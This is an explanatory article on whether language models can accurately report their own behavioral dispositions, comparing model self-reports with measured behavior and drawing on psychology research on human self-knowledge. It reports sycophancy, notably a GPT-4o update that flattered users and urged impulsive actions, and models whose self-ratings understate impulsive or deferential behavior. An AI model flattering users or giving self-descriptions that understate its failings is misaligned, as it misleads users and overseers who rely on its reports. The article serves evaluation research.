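# Which Behavioral Dispositions a Language Model Can Accurately Report About Itself

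## Dispositions, self-reports and how to compare them

A language model is a program that produces text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. When someone asks a model how often it gives way to an insistent user, how readily it refuses requests, or whether it would lie under pressure, its answer is a self-report. Researchers can also put the model in those situations, sample its responses and score them, which is called behavioral measurement. Comparing the two shows which traits the model reports accurately. Psychologists have long made the same comparison with people, whose accuracy about themselves varies with how visible a trait is (observability) and how strongly others regard it as good or bad (evaluativeness).

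Comparing self-reports with behavior matters because asking a model takes far less work than measuring what it does. When Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior, the simplest method used one short prompt per situation and returned a single number. To measure whether a model working as an airline's booking agent would break the airline's rules, they ran every task eight times, with up to 40 steps in each run. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, needed 104 model turns in sequence to measure sycophancy (deference to the user at the expense of truth or good advice) under a single setting. The main obstacle to measuring behavior is coverage rather than money. Their whole experiment, about 103,000 calls to eleven models, cost roughly $200, but behavioral tests reach only a small fraction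 of the settings a deployed model may meet, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, and long interactions with tools and several parties are hard to stage faithfully. Accurate self-reports could cover some of the settings that tests miss.

### Where a model's manner comes from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a learning algorithm uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal connection strengths until the model predicts well what comes next in a document. The resulting model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or an argument on a forum. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a set manner and values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main techniques as further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalizes those they do not.

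*The persona selection model*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposes a way to understand how post-training changes a model. In this view, a pretrained model can already write the part of a helpful assistant in a dialogue, much as it can write any other character, and post-training refines that character. Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it explains all of it.

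Small changes in post-training can change a model's manner a good deal. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. A disposition therefore belongs to a particular version of a model, and a measurement made before an update may not hold after it.

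### A disposition is a rate

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and researchers measure it as a rate of behavior over many situations. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) tested models on requests for advice. In one, a user had five minutes left to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had checked neither their work schedule nor their savings. Grok 4 recommended booking, while every human annotator preferred to wait. Grok 4's advice was impulsive in this case, but determining whether it tends to give impulsive advice requires looking at its recommendations in hundreds of others.

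Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote 2,262 scenarios covering four traits, each with two possible actions, one of which showed the trait. They sampled 20 responses per scenario, had another model match each response to one of the two actions, and calculated the share that showed the trait. Even on dilemmas that split the human annotators evenly, a model's 20 responses agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. Repeating a scenario therefore adds little information, and a good estimate of a disposition needs many different situations.

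Measuring a disposition also requires testing the model in different kinds of situation. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared the same models across four kinds of task, including making first-person decisions, giving advice and executing work. The rate at which a model showed a given trait differed by 23.4 percentage points on average between its highest and lowest task type. A statement such as "this model is cautious" doesn't specify which of those rates it describes.

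Researchers handle this by dividing a test into conditions, each a single situation or a group of similar items, and measuring the rate of the behavior in each one. In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, each condition is a subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. The model answers 20 questions in the subject, and after each answer a simulated user insists that a different option is correct. The rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons.

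### Forms of self-report

The most familiar form, agreement with a statement, comes from personality questionnaires. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that assistants in particular do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and had 25 models answer each item 30 times. Most items used a five-point scale. Such ratings have no natural unit, so a 4 out of 5 for caution does not convert into a percentage of requests refused. The ratings also depend on format. Contreras wrote some items as short scenarios with four options instead of as statements, and the two formats gave unrelated rankings of the models even when they were meant to measure the same trait (average correlation −0.07).

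A predicted rate has the same unit as a measured rate, so the two can be compared directly. Blandfort and Pawar described a situation and asked, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take the action in question. They accepted only a whole number as the reply.

They also used a forced choice, in which the model reads two situations and picks the one where it is more likely to act in the given way. Many such choices can be combined to rank the situations, but the ranking doesn't show how likely the model is to act that way in any one of them. An advantage of this format is that the model never has to give an incriminating number.

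Finally, the question can concern a single prompt. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, showed models a prompt and asked, for instance, how likely some feature was to appear in the response. Given a short programming exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability that its code would call one of Python's common built-in functions at 92%, but only one of its five sampled solutions did. Models can also describe themselves in free prose, but someone must turn the prose into a rating or a rate before checking it.

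### Four questions about accuracy

Researchers often run together four different questions about whether a report is accurate:

- Does it rank this model correctly among other models?
- Does it rank situations correctly within one model?
- Does it track changes between settings of one model?
- Does it predict a single response?

Someone choosing the less sycophantic of two assistants needs to know how the models rank. Each model provides only one data point, a self-report paired with a measured rate, so even a large study has few. Contreras had 25, as did Taubenfeld and colleagues. If every model understates its rate by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, but it can be wrong if some models understate more than others. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that all 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, although most recommended the impulsive action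 in more than half of the scenarios. They also found that the self-ratings often failed to rank the models correctly.

A company that has already chosen its model and wants to know where to add checks needs the ranking of situations. Blandfort and Pawar study whether, within one model, the predicted rates rise and fall with the measured ones across conditions. A good score does not require privileged access, which is information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks, because a subject in which one model abandons its answers may well be one in which most models do.

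A developer who adjusts a model wants to know whether its reports change when its behavior does. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the randomness of sampling, the random seed, the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and the strategy described in the questions, then correlated reports with behavior across 54 observations per model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) intervened more directly in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, altering the internal activity of four small models as they answered. Adjustments derived from descriptions of risk-loving or adventurous people clearly shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but clearly shifted behavior in two gambling tasks in none of 40. A developer who relied on the questionnaire after making such an adjustment would have wrongly concluded that the model's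 behavior had changed.

Predicting a single response is the narrowest of the four. Zeng, Assis and Wang added a short misleading remark to a grade-school arithmetic problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solve. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini did so in all ten. When asked, both models predicted that the edit would not change their answer. Scores on such tests need a baseline. If edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, always predicting no change is right 95% of the time without any insight into particular cases. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall frequencies.

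A model can pass on one of these questions and fail on another. Kocielnik and colleagues separated differences between models from differences between settings of one model. In a card game that measures risk-taking, questionnaire scores for neuroticism correlated with behavior in the expected direction across the eleven models (a standardized slope of 0.63) but were almost unrelated to it within a model (−0.05). On a test of implicit bias, the stated intention to avoid bias was unrelated to behavior across models (−0.03), but within a model a stronger intention was associated with more stereotyped responses (−0.63). With only eleven models, the across-model slope of 0.63 is imprecise, but pooling all the data into one correlation would have hidden both results. Accuracy can also differ between single responses and rates. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their answers to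 individual prompts, the models improved at that but not at predicting their rates.

### Correlation and signed bias

Two numbers describe most of what can go right or wrong with a predicted rate. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether reports and measurements rise and fall together. With x for the reported rate in each condition, y for the measured rate, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

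r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Signed bias is the average of x − y. A negative value means the reports understate the behavior, which makes the model look better when the behavior is bad.

A hypothetical model abandons correct answers when challenged, at different rates in five subjects. Reports A and B are two sets of predictions it might give of those rates.

| Subject | Measured rate | Report A | Report B |
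|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10% | 2% | 35% |
| Chemistry | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| History | 30% | 6% | 40% |
| Law | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Ethics | 50% | 12% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 7% | 30% |

The values in report A differ from their average by −5, −2, −1, 3 and 5, and the measured rates differ from theirs by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. The products of these pairs sum to 250. The squared differences sum to 64 and 1,000, so r = 250 / √64,000 = 0.99. The bias is 7 − 30 = −23 points. For report B, the products sum to −150 and the squared differences to 250 and 1,000, so r = −150 / 500 = −0.30, and the bias is zero.

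Report A is badly wrong about how often the model gives way, and a reader who believed it would think the problem minor. It is still more useful than the other report for deciding where to look, because it ranks ethics and law highest. A developer can also largely correct it with a few measurements. Suppose the developer measures only mathematics and ethics, finds rates of 10% and 50%, and uses those two points to draw a straight line relating reported to measured rates. For the other three subjects, the line gives estimates of 22%, 26% and 42%, against true values of 20%, 30% and 40%.

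If users push back equally often in all five subjects, report B gives the correct total of abandoned answers, 300 in every 1,000. Its figures for individual subjects are off by 16 points on average, compared with 23 for report A. But a developer who relied on report B would turn to history first and law last, and for a service that handles only legal questions, the report would predict half the true rate.

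A third possible report gives the same number for every subject, so it doesn't rank the subjects and its correlation is undefined. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, produced such a report on the sycophancy test, predicting that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. Blandfort and Pawar count the correlation of such reports as zero.

### Reliability and the noise ceiling

The example treats the measured rates as exact. Real ones come from limited samples and contain noise, which lowers every correlation, including that of a flawless report. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences:

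reliability = variance of the true rates / variance of the measured rates.

Now imagine a perfect predictor that outputs the true rates. Noise is unrelated to them, so their covariance with the measured rates is just the variance of the true rates. Dividing by the two standard deviations leaves the true spread over the measured spread, and that ratio is the square root of the reliability. This is the noise ceiling:

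highest expected correlation = √reliability.

An imperfect report reaches its correlation with the true rates multiplied by the same square root.

If the five rates in the table came from 20 questions each, chance would account for about 95 of the 250 squared percentage points of variance in the measured rates. Reliability would then be about 0.62 and the ceiling on the correlation about 0.79. Report A's 0.99 would exceed that ceiling, which can happen by luck with only five subjects and is a reason to distrust correlations over so few. With 200 questions per subject, the ceiling would rise to 0.98. Blandfort and Pawar estimate a ceiling for every combination of model and test by simulating repeated measurements, and they discard combinations with a reliability below 0.5, where noise accounts for more than half the variance.

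A modest correlation can indicate more agreement than it appears to, because unreliable ratings limit how high the correlation can be. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the 25 models' behavior. The reliability of those ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 depending on the trait, which caps their correlation with any questionnaire at roughly 0.55 to 0.78. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31 and the cap 0.56. Models' self-ratings correlated 0.40 with the human ratings, about 71% of that maximum.

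Reliable self-reports are easy to mistake for accurate ones. Contreras's questionnaire gave almost the same scores from one run to the next (correlations of at least 0.965), and scores on items about the same trait varied closely together. But the questionnaire's correlation with the human ratings, averaged over five traits, was 0.09.

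## What people can and cannot report about their own traits

People describe some of their own traits well and others badly. Personality psychologists, who have studied this for decades, explain much of the difference by how easily others can see a trait (observability) and how good or bad it is considered to be (evaluativeness). For example, people's reports of their own anxiety tend to be fairly accurate, while their reports of their own intelligence tend to be poor.

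### Measuring observability, evaluativeness and agreement

*An English list of trait words* (2022), a database of adjectives for researchers, gives "talkative" as an example of an observable trait and "intelligent" as an example of one that is hard to observe. Psychologists measure observability by asking a panel to rate each word with no particular person in mind, then averaging the ratings.

Evaluativeness is based on similar ratings of how desirable each trait is, but it measures how far a rating is from neutral in either direction. On a nine-point scale with 5 as neutral, traits rated 8.5 and 1.5 are opposites in desirability, but both have an evaluativeness of 3.5. "Kind" and "cruel" would both be highly evaluative, and "talkative" would be fairly neutral.

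To measure self-other agreement, researchers ask people to rate themselves on a trait, ask someone who knows each person to rate them on the same trait, and correlate the two sets of ratings. The correlation is high if people who call themselves talkative tend to have friends who call them talkative too. Agreement is far easier to study than accuracy because researchers don't have to measure how much anyone talks.

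According to the psychologist David Funder, a judge gets a trait right only if the person does something relevant where the judge can see it, and the judge notices it and interprets it correctly. Observable traits should therefore be easier to judge, and first impressions fit this account. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* (2021), people picked up what was distinctive about someone about twice as well on observable items as on hidden ones (coefficients of 0.16 and 0.08). Their ratings on the hidden items followed the profile of the average person much more closely than on the observable ones (0.85 against 0.43). Guessing the average is fairly accurate for most people, but it requires no knowledge of the individual.

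### Where self-ratings and peer ratings part

Oliver John and Richard Robins (1993) asked why people agree about some traits more than others, and whether a person is just one more observer of themselves. They looked at how agreement varied with how observable and desirable a trait was, and compared two kinds of agreement about the same person.

Peer-peer agreement is how closely two peers' ratings of a person match, and self-peer agreement is how closely the person's self-rating matches a peer's. If people saw themselves exactly as their peers do, the two levels of agreement would be equal, so lower self-peer agreement shows that people see themselves differently than their peers do.

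*Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that raters agreed more about traits that were easy to observe and less evaluative, such as extraversion, and that self-peer agreement was lower than peer-peer agreement overall. The gap appeared only for evaluative traits, and on neutral traits people agreed with their peers about as well as the peers agreed with one another.

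One explanation is that people distort their own ratings when a trait matters to them. Another is that peers share a distorted picture, perhaps because they have talked about the person being rated or all like that person. Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right, but a later experiment by John and Robins (1994) used psychologists' ratings as an outside standard. People took part in a group management task and rated their own performance and that of the others. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) reports that their ratings of peers correlated 0.84 on average with the psychologists' ratings, compared with 0.58 for their self-ratings. This favors the first explanation, though the psychologists were observers too and may have shared some of the peers' biases.

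### The self-other knowledge asymmetry model

Simine Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, used these findings to develop the self-other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model, a theory of which traits people judge more accurately in themselves and which traits others judge more accurately. The model has two premises.

The first premise is that people have more information about their own thoughts and feelings than their friends do. People feel their own nervousness, remember how they reacted to their first heartbreak and know what they were hoping for when they made a decision, while their friends have to infer all this. The advantage disappears for overt behavior, because friends can see and hear it too.

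The second premise is that people have more at stake when they judge their own intelligence or attractiveness than when they judge a friend's, because these traits make a large difference to a person's life. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, an essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire adds that motives can distort self-views in many directions, not always flattering ones. This matters for ordering accuracy because distortion changes how people rank only when it differs between people.

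Vazire predicted from these premises that people should judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, and that others should do better on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence. Neither side has an obvious advantage on traits that are both observable and neutral. These are comparisons between judges, so a person can be the best available judge of their own anxiety and still judge it poorly.

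To test the predictions, Vazire collected ratings of 165 participants from the participants themselves, four friends of each, and up to four strangers. The participants then did tasks that gave evidence independent of anyone's opinion. To measure anxiety, they gave a stern experimenter a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders watched the videos for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. A group discussion with no appointed leader showed who took charge. They also took intelligence and creativity tests.

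| Traits | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, self-esteem | Hard to observe, relatively neutral | Self-ratings more accurate than friends' ratings |
| Talkativeness, assertiveness | Easy to observe, relatively neutral | Self-ratings and friends' ratings about equally accurate |
| Intelligence, creativity | Highly evaluative | Friends' ratings more accurate than self-ratings |

According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, strangers judged extraversion, the broad and easily observed trait behind talkativeness and assertiveness, as accurately as friends and the participants themselves did. Both friends and strangers were less accurate than the participants on inner traits such as anxiety.

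In Vazire's research on intelligence and creativity, friends and relatives rated participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. But the friends and relatives were better at ordering people, because the participants they praised most tended to score highest on the tests. Self-ratings were "all over the place", as Vazire wrote in an article for the Association for Psychological Science, with some too high, some too low and almost no relationship to reality. Friends therefore had more signed bias but better ordering accuracy, and a researcher who checked only whether people flatter themselves would have judged the self-ratings better.

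The test has weaknesses, and Vazire wrote in the essay for the National Humanities Center that such studies were not the final word on self-knowledge. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, replying to the essay, pointed out that participants described themselves before giving the speech. Someone who has just called themselves anxious may make less effort to hide their nerves, so the description partly produces the behavior that later confirms it. People can't raise their score on an intelligence test in the same way. This effect would therefore produce much the same pattern that Vazire's theory predicts, with accurate self-ratings for anxiety and inaccurate ones for intelligence. Schwitzgebel also noted that reversing the order wouldn't help, because participants would then describe themselves with the speech fresh in their minds.

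### Ratings against recorded daily life

People may also behave differently in a laboratory than elsewhere, and the choice of criterion can determine whether self-ratings or observers' ratings look more accurate. Vazire and Mehl found that observers' ratings had mostly been more accurate in laboratory studies. In one study, ratings by informants (people who know the participant) correlated 0.44 on average with coded behavior, while self-ratings correlated only 0.28. Self-ratings had looked more accurate in studies of everyday life, but participants in those studies also reported the behavior used as the criterion. A person who misremembers how often they argue will make the same mistake in both reports, so the two will match even though both are wrong.

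Vazire and Mehl avoided this problem by recording people. Eighty students first rated how much they did various things compared with the average person, then wore a small audio recorder for four days, from Friday to Tuesday. The recorder switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes without signaling the wearer. This produced about 300 usable clips per person, or two and a half hours of sound. Research assistants coded each clip for activities such as laughing, watching television or sitting in class. Friends, parents and partners rated the students in the same way online.

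Before that, the researchers had asked 61 other people how accurate such ratings would be. They expected self-ratings to be more accurate than ratings by others on all 25 behaviors, with a near tie only for laughing. In the actual data, which covered the 20 behaviors that the recorder captured adequately, self-ratings and informants' ratings were equally accurate, each correlating 0.26 on average with recorded behavior. Combining several informants contributed little to their accuracy, because a single friend's ratings still correlated 0.23.

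| Behavior | Self-rating and recordings | Informants' ratings and recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Spending time with others | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The results differed widely between behaviors, which the averages don't show. Self-ratings and informants' ratings also contained partly different information, so using both can predict a person's behavior better than using either alone. Adding informants' ratings to self-ratings clearly improved the prediction for seven of the 20 behaviors, and adding self-ratings to informants' ratings also did so for seven.

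The study gives the SOKA model little direct support. Eight research assistants rated the behaviors for desirability and observability, and neither property predicted where self-ratings were accurate. Vazire and Mehl consider this test inconclusive because the 20 everyday activities differ little in how much people care about them. Arguing seems to contradict the model, because it is audible and undesirable, yet people rated their own arguing more accurately than others did. But arguing occurred in only 0.2% of clips, less than one clip per person on average, so a few arguments could have produced the result.

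Schwitzgebel's objection applies here too, since the students rated themselves before the recording began and could have adjusted their behavior to match. Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that this gave the self-ratings a slight advantage. But self-ratings did no better than informants' ratings, so either the students adjusted their behavior only a little or their self-knowledge was even weaker than the accuracy of their ratings suggests.

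Comparing oneself with "the average person" is also difficult because it requires knowledge of other people. A student can correctly report talking on the phone for an hour a day and still misjudge how that compares with the average. Both students and informants rated the students above average for laughing and slightly below average for arguing, and the informants were about as biased as the students. Some of the error in self-ratings may therefore come from not knowing how other people behave.

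### Where the theory fails

The most detailed challenge to the SOKA model comes from research on abilities. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) tested six abilities in 233 Austrian pupils aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18. Each pupil also estimated their own level of each ability, as did two randomly chosen classmates. The table gives the correlation between each kind of estimate and the test scores.

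| Ability | Self, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Self, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal intelligence | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Numerical intelligence | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Spatial intelligence | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Managing others' emotions | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

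People value all six abilities, so the simplest version of the theory predicts that classmates would judge every one of them more accurately than the pupils themselves. Classmates were clearly more accurate only on verbal intelligence at age 14, by Vazire's rule that a difference between two correlations matters when it exceeds 0.15. In Vazire's laboratory, friends had judged people's creativity better than the people themselves did, but classmates had no clear advantage on creativity here. Neubauer and colleagues had also used earlier research to predict the result for each ability separately, and most of those predictions failed too.

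Their procedure favored self-estimates because pupils rated each ability immediately after its test, when they had just seen how it went, while classmates gave their estimates at the end of the session. Neubauer and colleagues therefore regard the accuracy of the self-estimates as close to an upper limit. But the advantage was the same for every ability, so it doesn't explain why 14-year-olds judged their numerical skill well and their verbal skill with almost no accuracy.

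Feedback might explain this. Pupils receive marks in mathematics for years, and classmates see who solves the problems, whereas spatial ability is rarely graded. Neubauer and colleagues suggest this explanation for numerical ability and, more tentatively, for creativity. Vazire's group had found that a little feedback barely changes how people see themselves, but years of marks provide much more. If the explanation is right, people can judge even a highly valued trait well when they have enough evidence about it.

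A later study from the same research group casts doubt on the mechanism. Hofer, Langmann and colleagues (2022) measured the six abilities in 175 young adults and collected estimates from the participants, people who knew them and strangers who met them on a three-minute speed date. Participants judged most of their abilities more accurately than anyone else did. Only the people who knew them could estimate their verbal intelligence, and only the strangers could estimate their spatial intelligence. These differences did not follow how observable each ability was. They also did not follow how much each ability mattered to people's self-worth, although the motive premise requires that they do.

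*Believing in one's abilities* (2022) reports that, across the group's studies, others often judge a person's verbal intelligence better than the person does, both usually have some insight into the person's numerical intelligence and creativity, and people mostly know their own emotional abilities better than others do. The theory has held up better for the traits Vazire first tested than as a general rule. A trait's evaluativeness is a reason to doubt a self-report about it, but the report still has to be checked against behavior.

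### Moral traits, and agreement without accuracy

Research on moral traits shows why agreement and accuracy need separate tests. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, pairs of people who knew each other well rated themselves and each other on guilt proneness and on honesty–humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Self-other agreement was moderately high, but part of it could have come from projection, because participants tended to assume that the other person was like themselves. If two honest friends each assume this, their ratings will match even if neither has noticed how the other behaves. Agreement was still moderately high after the researchers removed this effect statistically, and they concluded that people who know each other well can detect moral character.

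That conclusion needs a measure of moral behavior, which ratings don't provide. Bollich (2016), in *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, sought one using Vazire and Mehl's recording method. 216 students reported how often they did various everyday moral things, and 982 of their peers reported on them too. The students then wore recorders for several days, and assistants coded the clips for behaviors such as expressing gratitude or sympathy. Students and peers agreed moderately, but neither group's reports corresponded well with the recorded behavior.

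A simple equation shows how both results can be true. Suppose each rating is a sum of three unrelated parts:

rating = actual behavior + belief shared by both raters + private error.

Let B be the share of a rating's variance that comes from actual behavior, S the share that comes from a belief the two raters have in common, and E the remainder, and suppose these shares are the same for both raters. The correlation between the two ratings is then B + S, and the correlation of either rating with actual behavior is √B. A correlation of 0.40 between the raters is equally consistent with a correlation with behavior of 0.63, if all the common variance comes from behavior, and of zero, if it all comes from a shared belief.

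People can easily come to agree about someone's character without anybody observing much of that person's behavior. People tell their friends stories in which they behave generously, and the friends have little reason to doubt them. Friends also hear about one another from the same third parties.

Disagreement doesn't prove inaccuracy either, because two raters who have seen different sides of a person can each be partly right. In Vazire and Mehl's study, self-ratings and informants' ratings of singing and of listening to music each added information that the other lacked. Funder therefore argued that research on accuracy should gather several kinds of evidence. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (2025) lists them as agreement between self and others, agreement among others, and successful prediction of behavior. Ratings of a trait can meet the first two criteria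 and still fail to predict behavior.

Bollich's result is limited because a few days of sound clips contain few expressions of sympathy, which makes the measurement noisy. If the recordings had a reliability of 0.25, for instance, even a perfectly accurate report would correlate only 0.5 with them. Gratitude and sympathy are also a small part of morality. The study gives good reason not to treat peers' agreement as proof that a person's moral self-description is accurate, but it doesn't show that people know nothing about their own moral conduct. Schwitzgebel had guessed that the correlation between how well people behave and how well they think they behave would be about zero. Vazire, who co-supervised Bollich's dissertation, suspected much the same.

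### Traits that are both inner and valued

The two premises of the SOKA model conflict when a trait is hard for others to observe and also strongly valued, because the person has both the best information about the trait and the strongest motive to misread that information. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova raised this case in reply to Vazire's essay. Another commenter gave the example of an arrogant colleague who may be deeply insecure and feel it in some sense, but never recognize it.

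Vazire answered that in such cases "evaluativeness trumps observability and self-knowledge is the loser". Other people aren't necessarily more accurate, since strangers and ordinary friends can't see the trait either. Vazire thought that very close others, such as a spouse, would probably judge it best, but offered this as an opinion in a discussion and had not tested it.

Closeness may not be enough to make someone a good judge of another person's traits. In *An other perspective on personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) combined 263 samples with ratings of 44,178 people and found that seeing someone often helps a little, but that substantial gains in accuracy require intimacy. The gains were largest for traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability. Intimacy helped only minimally with highly evaluative traits, such as agreeableness. A close relationship seems to supply missing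 information without removing whatever makes valued traits hard to judge. Affection may even make judgments less accurate. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Who knows you best?*, Vazire reports that she mostly stopped collecting ratings from parents because the ratings were useless.

Some evidence also goes against Vazire's rule. Managing one's own emotions is largely internal, and most people would like to be good at it. Yet the Austrian pupils' self-estimates of this ability correlated 0.37 and 0.39 with their test scores in the two age groups, while their classmates' estimates were nearly useless. The test asked pupils to choose the best way of handling a described situation, so it measured what they thought one should do more than what they did when upset. Even so, the result shows that wanting to look good doesn't always cancel the advantage of inside information.

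Honesty is probably the hardest case of this kind. Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, which nobody else can observe directly, and few labels are worse than "liar". Studies of honesty–humility show that people agree about who is honest, and Bollich's recordings cover gratitude and sympathy, so neither measures how often people say things they believe are false.

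This made the philosopher John Doris skeptical of self-knowledge. He argued that the blind spot is large, because most of the traits people care to ask about are evaluative, and that self-knowledge is of little use to people who can't tell when they have it. Vazire replied that people may have some sense of when they know themselves. The psychologist Erika Carlson had found that people's confidence in their judgments about themselves loosely tracks the accuracy of those judgments.

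## Observability and evaluativeness tested on language models

In Vazire's account of self-knowledge, people know things about themselves that others can't see, and they care how they come across. Language models differ from people on both points, so they may not share the human tendency to report visible, neutral traits accurately and valued ones inaccurately. Contreras compared models' self-ratings with their behavior on five traits. The results partly support the human pattern for verbosity but not for caution.

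### Which premises carry over

A person asked whether they interrupt people can recall recent conversations, but a model normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. When a questionnaire asks whether it tends to end responses with a disclaimer, it has no past responses to check. Yazan (2026) argues in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* that an assistant has to construct answers about itself from its training data, the norms of post-training and the prompt.

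A model could still report some habits accurately. The training that made it long-winded may also have changed what it writes about its own length, and later models can learn from people's online complaints about chatbots' habits. But the visibility of a habit contributes less to accurate self-reports in models than in people. Talkative people hear themselves talk, and their friends tease them about it, whereas only a model's observers learn about its habits directly from seeing them.

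People also have inside information about their feelings. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, looked for something similar in eight small open models. They trained probes (simple readouts of a model's internal activity) to track four states, including wellbeing and impulsivity, over 100 ten-turn conversations per model. After each turn, they asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9.

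The ratings were a poor measure of the model's internal state before the question. Even in the combinations of model and state where the two were clearly related, the earlier state explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the state after the question. The question moved the readout by about three standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last response. Artificially changing the internal state shifted the ratings in 25 of 32 combinations, so the two are connected. But a model's rating reflects its state after the question better than its state before, which is the one the researcher wanted to know about. These models had at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better, although accuracy didn't improve with size within that range.

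Vazire's other premise is that people protect their self-esteem. Yazan had four models choose which of two qualities a future update should improve, using every pairing of 32 qualities. Honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons on average, while the eight qualities related to self-esteem won 25.5%, and pride came last with 9.7%. The results show no sign that the models wish to think well of themselves, but they don't rule it out, because these are stated preferences and nearly half of the clear choices of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B flipped when Yazan swapped the order of the options.

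Post-training could distort self-descriptions without any such wish. If raters reward a model for sounding helpful and honest, it learns to describe itself that way whether or not it behaves that way. People flatter themselves to different degrees, but developers want many of the same qualities in an assistant, so post-training could push all their models toward the same self-description. The reports would then have a large signed bias and too little spread to rank the models.

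### What the scheme predicts for four dispositions

Ratings of trait words give a starting point for predicting which dispositions a model can report accurately. In *An English list of trait words*, "talkative" scored 3.70 out of 4 for observability, among the highest of 500 adjectives. "Sly" and "underhand", which describe concealed dishonesty, were among the hardest traits to observe. On a scale of social desirability from −3 to 3, "honest" scored 2.58, close to the top, and "guarded" was almost neutral at −0.10.

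| Disposition | Visible to others? | Valued? | Predicted self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Very | Weakly | Fairly accurate |
| Deference | Partly | Strongly | Too low, and poor at ranking models |
| Caution | Mostly | Weakly in people, perhaps strongly in assistants | Accurate only if caution is neutral for assistants too |
| Honesty | Hardly | Very strongly | Poor |

Deference is only partly visible because a reader who sees a model change its answer can't tell whether the change came from deference or from the merits of the user's objection. Caution is the most informative case because the prediction depends on whose values are used to judge it. People consider guardedness neither good nor bad, but developers train models explicitly on when to refuse. Contreras measured verbosity, deference and caution, but not honesty.

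### A questionnaire written for models

Earlier studies had mostly given models personality questionnaires written for people. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) describes one in which chatbots' self-reports correlated only weakly with users' perceptions of them. A weak correlation could mean that models describe themselves badly or that human trait words do not fit them. Contreras tried to remove this ambiguity by writing statements about what assistants do.

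The 300 items covered 12 tendencies, including agreeing with users, refusing requests, hedging and apologizing. For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements and five short scenarios. The statements described observable habits rather than feelings, avoided words such as "always" and "never", and made no comparisons with other models. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered each item in a new conversation.

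Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose scores rise and fall together. It kept 100 of the 240 statements, in five groups called factors:

- Responsiveness (29 statements) is about adapting to the user and engaging with them.
- Deference (26) is about staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness (16) is about caution and refusing ambiguous requests.
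- Boldness (10) is about being original, confident and opinionated.
- Verbosity (19) is about adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help.

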